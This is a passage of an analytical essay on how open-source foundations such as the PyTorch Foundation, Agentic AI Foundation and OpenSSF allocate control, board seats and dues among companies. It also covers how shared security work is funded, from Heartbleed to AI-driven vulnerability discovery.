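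These limits prevent a company from paying for a board seat and using it to make the maintainers accept its code. But they also protect whatever influence Meta has through its engineers, because the board that can outvote Meta has no authority over most technical decisions.

The exception is the lead maintainer, whom the board can remove or replace with a four-fifths vote. On a board of 15, that takes 12 votes, so any four members can block it. Meta's single vote can't block a removal on a board of five or more. A lead maintainer probably wouldn't lose the job over one unpopular technical decision, because the threshold is high, but the other firms have a remedy if the lead maintainer openly favours one company.

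A weakness of this arrangement is that two-thirds of the board can amend the charter if the Linux Foundation approves. On a board of 15, ten members and the Linux Foundation could therefore lower the four-fifths threshold or give the board power over the licence. The Linux Foundation also has final authority over the money, so members have to trust it as well as each other.

The transfer changed less in practice than the table suggests. Meta runs its own services on code taken directly from PyTorch's main version. Outside firms could propose and review changes to that code, but only Meta employees could give final approval and merge them. Yue and Nagle found that this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the transfer. PyTorch's developers had by then publicly acknowledged the problem for at least three years.

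### Why a founder gives up control

*Boundary Organizations* (O'Mahony and Bechky, 2008) examines how open-source communities came to work with firms that defended proprietary software, using interviews and observation in four community projects. The two sides disagreed about a lot but shared some interests, and the projects created separate organisations through which both sides could pursue those interests. These boundary organisations, as O'Mahony and Bechky call them, helped the two sides manage governance, membership, ownership and control over production.

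The four tests cover much of the same ground as O'Mahony and Bechky's study. Names and licences are matters of ownership, maintainers control production, and votes are part of governance. But the projects in that study began as communities and needed a way to deal with companies. PyTorch began inside a company, so its foundation also had to separate the project from its founder.

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied why founders agree to give up control. He looked at 43 pieces of AI software that organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. Forty-two went to LF AI & Data, a directed fund for AI and data projects, and the other was PyTorch. He collected 40 of the presentations donors made beforehand and 37 of the blog posts that followed. Maintainers of 16 projects answered a questionnaire, and he interviewed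 ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

All 16 respondents rated attracting new contributors as important. Eighty-eight per cent said the same about wider adoption, 81 per cent about open governance and 63 per cent about influencing industry standards. Osborne concluded that companies mostly value open governance as a means to the other goals. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that started at Uber, told him that companies would rather stay out of a project if a possible competitor had started it.

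Customers can want neutrality too. A consultancy developed Kedro, a tool for organising data projects, and its clients worried about what would happen to the code if the team disappeared. One maintainer thought senior managers had agreed to publish the code only because of this pressure.

Managers made the decision to donate a project to a foundation in 44 per cent of cases, and developers pushed for it in 38 per cent. The Ludwig maintainer donated the project, which he called his "baby", so that it would survive a reorganisation and his own departure from the company. An engineer in that position wants the founding company to give up control.

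Some donors may also hope to hurt a competitor. Two Kedro maintainers guessed that Meta had transferred PyTorch to defeat TensorFlow, Google's rival software, which remained under Google's control. They had no inside knowledge of Meta's decision, and none of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire. Yue and Nagle suggest instead that sole control of PyTorch became less valuable to Meta, and outside investment relatively more valuable, as the ways of making money from AI became clearer.

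Osborne's evidence is good on what donors hoped for but much weaker on what they got, and it leaves out companies that considered donating a project and decided against it. He disclosed that he was also a research contractor for the Linux Foundation, a role that probably made people there more willing to talk to him. The maintainers he interviewed varied in their enthusiasm. One who worked on Elyra, another machine-learning tool, said that in all the projects he had seen, the main inventors were still in charge after the change. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough.

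Osborne noted that companies had transferred software to neutral foundations, but no AI models. He suggested this might be because nobody had an established way to govern a model jointly, or because companies could get what they wanted just by releasing their models.

### Who contributed after Meta let go

Yue and Nagle measured what happened to contributions. They explain why control should matter using the hold-up problem, a standard idea in economics. A firm has to spend money on something useful only within a particular relationship, and the other party can then take advantage of the firm.

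Suppose a chipmaker can spend $10 million on making its chips run PyTorch well and would earn $15 million from the extra sales. If there is a 40 per cent chance that Meta will later drop support for the chips and wipe out the earnings, the chipmaker can expect only $9 million and should not invest. If neutral governance cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected earnings are $13.5 million and the investment is worthwhile. (I made up these numbers for illustration.)

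A company that uses PyTorch to build an app faces less risk than a chipmaker because it depends on the general commands that all users share, which Meta has little reason to break. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that the transfer would bring in more work from chipmakers than from app developers and cloud providers.

The researchers collected the public record of changes to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. It covered 4,138 contributors, of whom 1,402 worked for Meta, 265 for chipmakers and 304 for other outside companies. Most of the rest had no known employer. The researchers identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had agreed to the transfer in principle that spring and had approached a few companies.

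Their main measure was the chance that a contributor made at least one change in a given month. They estimated that this rose from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent for people at chipmakers, and fell from about 12 per cent to 11 per cent for people at other outside companies. The paper describes the chipmakers' increase as 47 per cent, but by the estimates in its table the rate roughly doubled.

The rate for all outside companies together rose from about 11 to 15 per cent. This increase was statistically significant during the transition but not afterwards, when the data were noisier. Activity by Meta's employees rose during the transition and then dropped sharply. As a result, the total number of contributors hardly changed.

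ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and raised interest in AI, which could also explain the increase. Yue and Nagle checked this by looking at outside companies' contributions to TensorFlow, which had stayed with Google. If the AI boom had caused the increase, chipmakers should have pulled ahead of other companies there too, but they did not.

Outside firms tended to reduce their work in the same parts of the code where Meta reduced its own. This is the opposite of what one would expect if chipmakers were filling gaps left by Meta's engineers.

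The timing is harder to explain. Chipmakers became more active during the transition, before the public knew about the transfer. Some may have heard about it privately, but Yue and Nagle had no record of which companies Meta had approached. The later increase came mainly from chipmakers that were not on the first board, and these seem less likely to have known in advance. Some of these firms may have been planning to support PyTorch anyway.

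The study also covers only one transfer, and it has no comparison group within PyTorch that was sure to be unaffected by the transfer. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although according to the study the foundation had no role in the analysis. The finding that total activity barely changed also does little to promote the foundation.

I think the results show only that giving up control probably helped attract firms whose own products depended on PyTorch. There is little sign that it attracted Meta's direct competitors. Yue and Nagle identified only two among the contributors. Google worked almost entirely on making PyTorch run on its own chips, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made eight changes in three and a half years. Most of the rivals who cooperated through PyTorch, such as AMD and Intel, competed with each other rather than with Meta.

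### Dominance inside a neutral foundation

A foundation can have neutral rules and still depend on a few companies. OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud data centres, had an independent foundation, but about 10 per cent of the companies involved made 80 per cent of the commits (recorded code changes), according to earlier research that Osborne cites. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) add in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* that 20 per cent of companies employed 80 per cent of the contributors. They also note that IBM dominated Eclipse projects long after it helped set up the Eclipse Foundation.

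This objection is serious if neutrality is supposed to mean equal influence. People who write most of the code know it best, tend to become maintainers and can shape a project without winning a vote. A small company with a formal right to take part may have no engineer to spare.

But the OpenStack figure measures work, not control. If 200 companies take part, 10 per cent is 20 competing companies, which is very different from one company doing everything. Nor does the figure show whether the leading companies used their position against anyone. If a foundation controls a project's name and official version, even a dominant contributor can't take the name away or put that version under a new licence.

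Neutral rules protect a smaller firm from the worst outcomes but don't give it much say in ordinary decisions. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants to know that the software will still be available in five years, but not for one that needs the maintainers to accept a particular feature this year.

### Cooperation without neutrality

Rivals also work together on projects that one company controls. Osborne and colleagues studied three such projects: PyTorch before the transfer, TensorFlow, and Transformers, a library from the start-up Hugging Face for downloading and adapting AI models. They analysed the code history up to September 2022 and interviewed ten contributors who worked for companies. In each project, the host company made about 80 per cent of the commits and outside companies about 20 per cent.

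The cooperation was strategic, non-strategic or contractual. Firms adapted PyTorch or TensorFlow to particular hardware, added their models to Transformers, fixed bugs and did development work that others had outsourced to them. In some projects, companies worked directly with each other, while in others most of the collaboration went through the host.

Rivals can share code without a neutral foundation. When a contribution takes little work or brings a quick benefit, as a bug fix does, the contributing firm has little to lose if the host later changes the rules.

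Osborne and colleagues found that the host's power affected how others took part. The host could change the licence on its own, control development too tightly, or leave too much of it to outsiders. They picked the three projects with the largest communities from a list of 184 AI projects, so the study can't show how many company-hosted projects failed to attract outside firms.

Nvidia shows why some companies can do without neutral governance. It had contributed to PyTorch for years under Meta's control, and it was the only chipmaker in Yue and Nagle's company-by-company comparison whose contributions did not rise around the transfer. They speculate that Meta could hardly have stopped supporting Nvidia's chips because they were so popular. A chipmaker with few customers lacked that protection, so it had more to gain from Meta's loss of control.

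## What each membership tier buys

A firm can use and contribute to a project's code without joining a foundation, so foundations raise money by selling other benefits, such as board seats, votes on the budget, publicity and early information. Each membership tier offers a defined set of these benefits for a given level of annual dues, and the more expensive tiers include more of them.

Membership tiers offer paying firms something free riders can't have, such as a committee seat. This only partly solves free riding, because a firm that wants the software but doesn't want a seat still has little reason to pay.

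### Seats at the PyTorch Foundation

Under the Linux Foundation's participation agreement for PyTorch, a platinum member pays $350,000 a year and commits to two years. A gold member pays $150,000. Silver dues depend on the number of employees, from $5,000 for a company with fewer than 50 to $75,000 for one with 5,000 or more. The count includes parent and sister companies, so a large company can't pay lower dues by joining through a small subsidiary. Approved non-profits pay nothing. Companies must also join the Linux Foundation itself, which adds at least $5,000 to $20,000, depending on their size.

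Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board. Gold members get one seat for every three of them, and silver members get one for every ten, up to three seats. Fractions round down, but a tier with any members gets at least one seat. The technical advisory council, which coordinates the foundation's projects, sends its chair to the board. The board may also add one representative of the non-profits.

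Suppose the foundation has 12 platinum, 7 gold and 24 silver members, and the board hasn't given the non-profits a seat. Suppose also that the silver members pay $25,000 each on average.

| | Members | Board seats | Total dues | Dues per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 12 | 12 | $4,200,000 | $350,000 |
| Gold | 7 | 2 | $1,050,000 | $525,000 |
| Silver | 24 | 2 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Technical council | – | 1 | – | – |
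| Total | 43 | 17 | $5,850,000 | – |

Platinum members have 71 per cent of the seats and pay 72 per cent of the dues, so they pay no less than average per vote. Gold members pay the most per seat. Each platinum member gets its own seat, which it can fill with whomever it likes. A gold member shares two seats with six other companies and could go for years without an employee on the board.

The price of a silver seat depends on the size of the companies that share it. Ten companies with fewer than 50 employees each would pay a total of $50,000 for one seat, while ten very large companies would pay $750,000. Silver members after the thirtieth pay dues but don't add seats.

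Most decisions need a simple majority, so the 12 platinum members could pass a budget without anyone else's vote. Removing PyTorch's lead maintainer requires four-fifths, which would be 14 of the 17 votes, so they couldn't do that alone.

They do have exactly the two-thirds needed to amend the charter and lower that threshold first, so only the Linux Foundation could stop them.

Platinum members also have a say in who fills the other five seats. Each gold or silver member may nominate one employee, but the board, where platinum members hold a majority, chooses among the nominees. Every platinum member also has a seat on the technical council. With seven gold members electing two representatives to the council, platinum members outnumber everyone else on it unless at least ten projects have seats. Platinum members could therefore choose the council's chair, who sits on the board.

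All of this assumes that 12 companies vote together, and many of them are competitors. AMD and Nvidia are unlikely to agree on a lead maintainer who favours one company's chips. Platinum members are more likely to agree on matters that divide them from smaller members, such as which projects get money. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether they vote together, because board meetings are private unless a majority decides otherwise.

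### Dues at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation also charges $350,000 for platinum membership, but allows only eight platinum members. The Stack, a technology news site, listed them at the launch in December 2025: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's price list now marks the platinum tier "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000, and silver costs from $5,000 to $75,000 depending on headcount. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more than these rates.

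The launch membership implies a substantial income. The Stack counted 18 gold members at launch. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the foundation had 146 members in February 2026, 97 of them new. The other 49 were launch members, and 23 of those must have been silver.

| | Members at launch | Dues each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | $2,800,000 |
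| Gold | 18 | $200,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Silver | 23 | $10,000 | $230,000 |
| Total | 49 | – | $6,630,000 |

The $10,000 for silver is a guess at the average. The total would have been about $6.5 million if every silver member had been in the smallest size band, and about $8.1 million if all had been in the largest. The estimate also assumes that everyone paid the list price for existing Linux Foundation members.

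Gold members together paid more than platinum members, but platinum members had eight guaranteed board seats, while gold members could nominate people for one shared seat. Zhong Wu of Shopify joined the board in January 2026 to represent gold members.

The gap in payments has since widened. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 more gold members in February, and four more had joined by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). In August, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reported that Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo had also joined as gold members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named another seven in October. If none has left, the foundation has at least 50 gold members, who together owe at least $10 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from platinum members.

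At the PyTorch Foundation, 50 gold members would have 16 seats, twice as many as eight platinum members would have. The Agentic AI Foundation's list of benefits offers gold members "a shared Gold seat". The list makes benefits subject to the foundation's charter and gives no ratio of seats to members.

The PyTorch Foundation's board may not turn members away on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds, and each new platinum member dilutes the votes of the others. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the limit of eight means that IBM and Alibaba can't buy a guaranteed seat unless a place opens up or the limit rises. The limit also protects the eight companies that joined first from being outvoted by later platinum members.

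### OpenSSF, and what the extra money is for

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has no tier between premier and general. Existing Linux Foundation members pay $250,000 for premier membership or between $5,000 and $50,000 for general membership.

| | PyTorch Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | $350,000 | $350,000, limit of eight | $250,000 |
| Middle tier | $150,000 | $200,000 | None |
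| Tier priced by headcount | $5,000 to $75,000 | $5,000 to $75,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| Top members' seats | One each | One each | One each |
| Other companies' seats | One per three gold members; one per ten silver, up to three | A shared gold seat | One per ten general members, up to three |
| How other companies get their seats | The board picks from nominees | Election | General members elect them |

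General members of OpenSSF choose their own representatives. General members of LF Edge, the edge-computing fund, do too, electing one representative a year as a class under its charter (LF Edge, 2021). The Linux Foundation evidently doesn't require the PyTorch method, in which the board picks smaller members' representatives. Election lets these members choose who represents them, though it gives them fewer seats than they might like.

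The prices give a rough idea of how much large companies value the higher tiers. A company with more than 5,000 employees could join the Agentic AI Foundation as a silver member for $75,000. JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Visa chose gold, which costs $125,000 more. At OpenSSF, a company of that size pays $200,000 more for premier membership than for general membership. The extra money doesn't buy any code, so the companies presumably want the tier's other benefits or want to be seen as generous.

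Some benefits have a fairly clear market value. OpenSSF gives premier members 50 places a year on its training courses and general members ten. Publicity is harder to value. The Agentic AI Foundation accepts up to six blog posts a year from a platinum member, four from a gold member and two from a silver member, as long as the posts don't promote a product. It also invites platinum members to give keynote speeches at some of its events.

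Early information could be worth more. Gold and platinum members get early access to the Agentic AI Foundation's initiatives and reports. An older list of benefits, on the foundation's *Members* page, also included early access to conformance programmes, which test whether a product follows a standard. A vendor that saw the test before its rivals could be the first to advertise passing it. The current list doesn't mention these programmes.

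### Do firms buy influence?

The Stack reported that each platinum member had paid $350,000 to ensure its "influence" over the foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects. The word came from the foundation's own sales material. The older *Members* page promised platinum members that influence, along with "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". The current page offers "direct input" instead, but platinum members still have their seats. In *A Stronger Voice*, a June 2026 post for the foundation's website, Pineda (2026) told companies that new members could still "shape the agenda, not just join it". Given this advertising, the foundation has little reason to object when a journalist says that its members are paying for influence.

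The usual reply is that the influence does not extend to the technology. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer things alone, and that project maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions. When Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools, the project's announcement described a similar division of control (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The board controls investments, the budget, member recruitment and approval of new projects, while each project sets its own technical direction. MCP's existing maintainers stayed in place.

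The division is real, as is the similar bar in the PyTorch charter. Companies get influence over the code by employing maintainers, whether or not they pay dues. For example, one of MCP's core maintainers works for Anthropic.

But the reply leaves two gaps. First, a gold member may still worry about eight platinum members acting together, even if no single member can steer. Second, someone has to decide which projects the foundation will support. That decision requires technical judgement, and maintainers of the existing projects do not make it.

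### The Technical Committee

The board gave the first part of this job to a Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, wrote in February 2026 that the committee had one representative from each of the eight platinum members. A roster on the Agentic AI Foundation's website from around July 2026 lists the same eight companies, with Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair.

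The PyTorch Foundation's technical council also has a seat for every platinum member, but gold members elect representatives to it and projects can have seats too. The Agentic AI Foundation's committee has no seats for gold members' representatives or for projects, though some of its members work on the projects. Block's representative, for example, created goose, an agent-building tool that Block donated.

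According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for proposing a project, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, or five of eight, to be accepted. The committee, which also decides how mature the project is, then refers it to the board for final approval.

Suppose a start-up proposes a protocol that competes with MCP. Four committee members can block it by voting no or not attending. If the committee approves it, it goes to a board where the same eight companies have guaranteed seats. Anthropic, which created MCP, would have a vote on the competing protocol at both stages. The other seven might welcome an alternative to a standard that came from Anthropic, but they have also built products that work with MCP.

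The process does have safeguards. The committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone observe, which makes it much more open than the PyTorch Foundation's board. A project's backers do not have to be members, and getting a project accepted does not earn them a board seat. If the committee declines a project, it gives its reasons publicly, and the backers can reapply after three months if they have made progress. They keep their code but go without the foundation's services and the credibility of its name.

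Platinum members also led the foundation's seven working groups at first. These groups propose solutions to shared problems such as security and payments by AI agents. Nalley says in one place that platinum members chair all the groups and in another that the chairs come from the platinum and gold tiers. All members could take part. Under the changes Pineda described in June, silver members can also chair groups, and any member can propose a new one. This gives smaller members more say in what the foundation discusses, but no vote on which projects it accepts.

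The committee's rules have become easier on young projects. They used to require wide use in production and a range of maintainers, which suited MCP and goose but kept most newer projects out. Manik Surtani, the Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer, who used to run open source at Block, thinks the foundation copied these requirements from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which started when there were plenty of mature projects to choose from (*Catch Them Early*, 2026). That explanation is more plausible than a plan to exclude rivals, but the old rules still favoured projects that large companies had already made popular.

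In September 2026 Surtani announced that the board and the committee had added a Sandbox level. To enter, a project needs a working program, a named and active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that it should exist. It gets basic infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding or marketing. If it doesn't apply for the next level, Growth, within 12 months, the committee will discuss archiving it.

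To reach Growth, a project needs two unaffiliated organisations using it in production, six months of code changes from at least two organisations, and a written plan that a sponsor on the committee accepts. The new level therefore lets more projects in but leaves the eight companies in control of which ones advance. A start-up with a rival to MCP would now find it easier to join, but would still have to persuade an employee of one of those companies to sponsor its move to Growth.

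The charge that members buy influence is therefore fair for the foundation's money and choice of projects, but much weaker for the code inside each project. The membership rules don't show whether the eight companies have used their position to hold back a rival. Surtani promised to publish the number of projects accepted, promoted and archived each year. Those counts would be more useful if they also showed where each project came from, because a committee that favoured its own members would promote their projects more often than equally good ones from outside.

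## Shared security work at OpenSSF

The Agentic AI Foundation's members build products on the software they share, whereas OpenSSF's members pay mainly to prevent attacks through software that they all use but don't own. Preventing an attack benefits a paying firm's rivals as well as the firm itself, whether or not the rivals paid. Joint work on AI safety would face the same free-rider problem, which makes OpenSSF the closest precedent for it.

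### Why shared code gets too little security work

Suppose 200 firms use the same encryption library, a thorough review and repair of its code would cost $1 million, and without it each firm can expect to lose $50,000 to attacks. The review would save the firms $10 million in total, but a firm that paid for it alone would spend $1 million to save $50,000. Splitting the bill would cost each firm $5,000, but a firm that refused to pay would still get the repaired library with the next update if the others went ahead.

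In the earlier example of five firms and one component, a firm that stayed out had to maintain private patches and do without features its customers wanted. Free riding on security work has fewer drawbacks, because a fix usually protects everyone else who uses the software as well as it protects the firm that paid for it.

Firms also have reasons to undervalue the work. When criminals steal a company's customer records, the customers bear part of the loss, so the company's own $50,000 understates the damage. A manager who pays for a successful review also has little to show for it, since nobody can point to an attack that it prevented.

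As in the five-firm example, a firm with enough at stake, such as a big cloud provider, may pay for all the security work even if no other firm contributes. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian showed that, under simple assumptions, when security depends on the firms' combined effort, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free ride.

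### From Heartbleed to Log4Shell

Many websites use OpenSSL, a free library, to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL lets a computer check that a connection is still working by sending a short message, along with its length, for the other computer to send back. From 2012, OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

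Researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, in April 2014. The project had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, though it also earned money from contracts.

Less than three weeks later, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for widely used but neglected software. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The fund paid developers to work on OpenSSL and set up a badge for projects that follow good security practice.

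OpenSSF took over this work in August 2020, when the Linux Foundation combined the initiative with a similar group led by GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary. Four months later, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds, a company with thousands of corporate and government customers. In October 2021, OpenSSF announced $10 million in commitments from its members.

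The next emergency came two months later and involved Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events such as failed logins. Log4j treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer, so an attacker could take over a server by typing that text into a login form. So many products contained Log4j, often inside another component, that companies first had to find out whether they used it. In OpenSSF's *2022 Annual Report*, board chair Jamie Thomas of IBM said the flaw, known as Log4Shell, had made industry cooperation more urgent.

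### What the 2022 plan asked for and what it got

The White House called a meeting on open-source security in January 2022. In May, more than 90 executives from 37 companies met federal officials in Washington, where OpenSSF presented its Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan. OpenSSF sought about $150 million over two years for ten areas of work, including developer training, digital signatures, audits, a shared incident response team, and the replacement of code written in languages prone to memory errors like the one behind Heartbleed.

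Companies pledged $30 million, a fifth of the target. It is much harder to establish how much of that they paid, but the grants can be added up.

Most of the grants came from Alpha-Omega, a project associated with OpenSSF that Google and Microsoft had started in February 2022 with $5 million. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added $2.5 million that December. The "Alpha" part works with maintainers of the most critical projects, and "Omega" was meant to look for flaws in at least 10,000 other widely used ones.

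| | $ million |
|---|---|
| The plan's two-year budget | about 150 |
| Pledges at the May 2022 summit | 30 |
| Alpha-Omega grants in 2022 | just over 2 |
| All Alpha-Omega grants to the end of 2024 | over 9 |
| Alpha-Omega grants in 2025 | 5.8 |
| OpenSSF technical grants, 2024 and 2025 | 0.8 |

The two bodies gave out roughly $16 million in four years, about a tenth of what the plan had called for in two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the donors because it leaves out OpenSSF's staff and training courses, and a company could have kept its pledge by paying its own engineers to work on shared code. These omissions could explain the gap only if companies did a great deal of uncounted work.

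Some parts of the plan went ahead anyway. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, became generally available in October 2022, and a library for producing software ingredient lists got a grant. But at the end of 2022, the group responsible for the incident response team still had to publish a plan and find funding. The Linux Foundation announced a team of this kind in June 2026.

### How Sigstore and SLSA work

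Someone who downloads a program needs to know that it came from its real developer and that nobody has altered it since. Digital signatures have made this possible to check for decades, but a developer had to guard a secret key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign anything. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with one that lasts a few minutes.

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. An automated build system can use an identity of its own.
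2. The developer's computer creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them.
3. Sigstore's certificate service confirms the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The computer calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the fingerprint and discards the private key.
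5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate, with the time, in a public log that nobody can edit without others being able to notice.
6. The user's computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. It also confirms that the certificate names the expected account, and that the log shows the signing took place before the certificate expired.

The last step works only if the user knows which account to expect. A valid signature also doesn't make the code harmless. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and had authority to publish new versions, so Sigstore would have accepted the signature.

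By late 2024, 62,618 projects on GitHub were using Sigstore, and its log held 144 million signatures made since the 2022 release, according to OpenSSF's *2024 Annual Report*. The number of separate identities using the log each month rose from 5 or 6 million in January 2025 to 14 or 15 million in September (*2025 Annual Report*). An identity can be an automated build job, so the number of developers is far lower. Nvidia has begun using Sigstore to sign AI models in its public catalogue.

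A signature on a finished program doesn't show how it was built. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code while the company's systems were building the product, and SolarWinds then signed the result. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is a specification for securing the build process. It has three main levels. At the first, the build system records the source code and process used to make the file. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one. The third requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the project's build instructions.

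Before installing the program, a user's computer can check that the record names the project's official code repository and the expected build service. If an attacker built an altered version on a laptop, the record would be missing or wrong. Projects often use Sigstore to sign these records, so each tool makes the other more useful.

SLSA's users are harder to count because nobody has to register to follow it. Early adopters included Flatcar Linux, an operating system for servers, which reached level three in 2022. Scorecard, a third OpenSSF tool, automatically checks a project's security practices and gives it a score. About 3,400 code repositories displayed their scores in 2024. The badge program that the Core Infrastructure Initiative started had 7,680 participating projects that year, up from just over 5,000 in 2022, but only 1,544 had earned even the basic badge.

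Many projects use these tools, but the figures don't measure whether attacks have become rarer, which is the result the members were paying for.

### Who paid for what in 2025

OpenSSF had 117 members in 2025, down from 126 the year before. It had more than 267 active contributors from 112 organisations. The previous year's report gave 2,239 technical contributors across all projects, but that must be a much broader count. The regular workforce is small in any case. For example, the working group on critical projects had only four to six regular contributors.

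OpenSSF's technical council awarded $663,248 to 14 technical initiatives, compared with $100,000 to five in 2024. The average grant rose from $20,000 to about $47,000, still well below an American engineer's annual salary. Six grants went to work related to SLSA. Others paid for security audits, technical writers, design help and a summer mentorship programme with four participants.

The same annual report lists $5.8 million invested in 14 critical open-source projects. This is separate money, although the number of recipients is the same. OpenSSF identified Alpha-Omega as the payer when announcing new funding in 2026. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names AWS, Google and Microsoft as its funders. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI joined them in March 2026, so most of the 2025 money probably came from the original three.

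The technical grants and the Alpha-Omega grants totaled about $6.5 million, nine-tenths of it from Alpha-Omega. A few companies with enormous exposure pay for most of the repairs and everyone else benefits, which is close to what Varian's model predicts.

The other members contribute through dues. Fifteen companies had their own directors on OpenSSF's board in 2025, and if each paid the current $250,000 price of premier membership, their dues came to $3.75 million. The technical grants were less than a fifth of that. OpenSSF has a staff of 16, holds events and runs free courses that attracted nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025. Dues evidently go mostly towards running OpenSSF and its services, while repairs to other people's software depend on large gifts.

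It isn't clear how fast those gifts were growing before 2026. OpenSSF put Alpha-Omega's grants for 2024 at $5 million, but Alpha-Omega itself reported nearly $6 million. If the higher figure is right, there was no growth in 2025.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Until recently, maintainers' main complaint about AI was that people used it to send them nonsense. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, ended its payments for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because it was receiving so many low-quality ones. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the problem has since changed. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Poireault that maintainers had been receiving large numbers of genuine findings since the spring of 2026. Robinson linked this to the release of stronger models to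 security researchers, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The Erlang programming language and its libraries had one publicly catalogued vulnerability in January and 80 in August.

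A model can now find a flaw in minutes, but fixing it still takes several steps. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and matters in practice, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Users then have to install it. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026*, a survey supported by OpenSSF, found that false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30 per cent.

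Finding a vulnerability and fixing it also bring different rewards. A bank that scans a library learns about its own exposure, a researcher earns credit, and an AI company gets an advertisement for its model. The person who writes the fix is in the same position as the firm that pays $1 million to save $50,000. Quincy Castro, head of information security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had been using frontier models to "find vulnerabilities they are not equipped to fix".

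The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges security audits, has six researchers working through a backlog of roughly 450 reported issues, or about 75 each, and helping maintainers with fixes, according to *SEIRs*, Alpha-Omega's web page about security engineers it funds.

Checking AI findings before reporting them reduces the burden on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

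AI can write patches too. At the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA with advice from OpenSSF, the entrants' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. Models have improved a lot since then, so writing a patch may soon be easy, but a maintainer responsible for the code still has to review it. FreeBSD, a free operating system, uses AI to look for flaws but has people write every patch by hand.

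### New money and new groups in 2026

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. The donors were Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They represent five companies, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five may have contributed equally. Neowin's *Google announces multi-million-dollar investment in open-source security* quotes Google's statement that the money should move security "beyond vulnerability discovery to actually deploying fixes".

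Alpha-Omega uses some of its funding to support 26 security engineers who work inside 11 open-source communities, including those for Linux, PHP and Rust. They check reports before maintainers see them and help write fixes. Alpha-Omega projects that they will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. The projection is based on two-week surveys of the engineers. It combines checked reports and fixed flaws, so it can't show how much of the gap the engineers are closing.

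Drupal, a system for managing websites, published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. An advisory normally comes with a fix, so the funded engineers and Drupal's volunteers appear to have fixed a large number of flaws.

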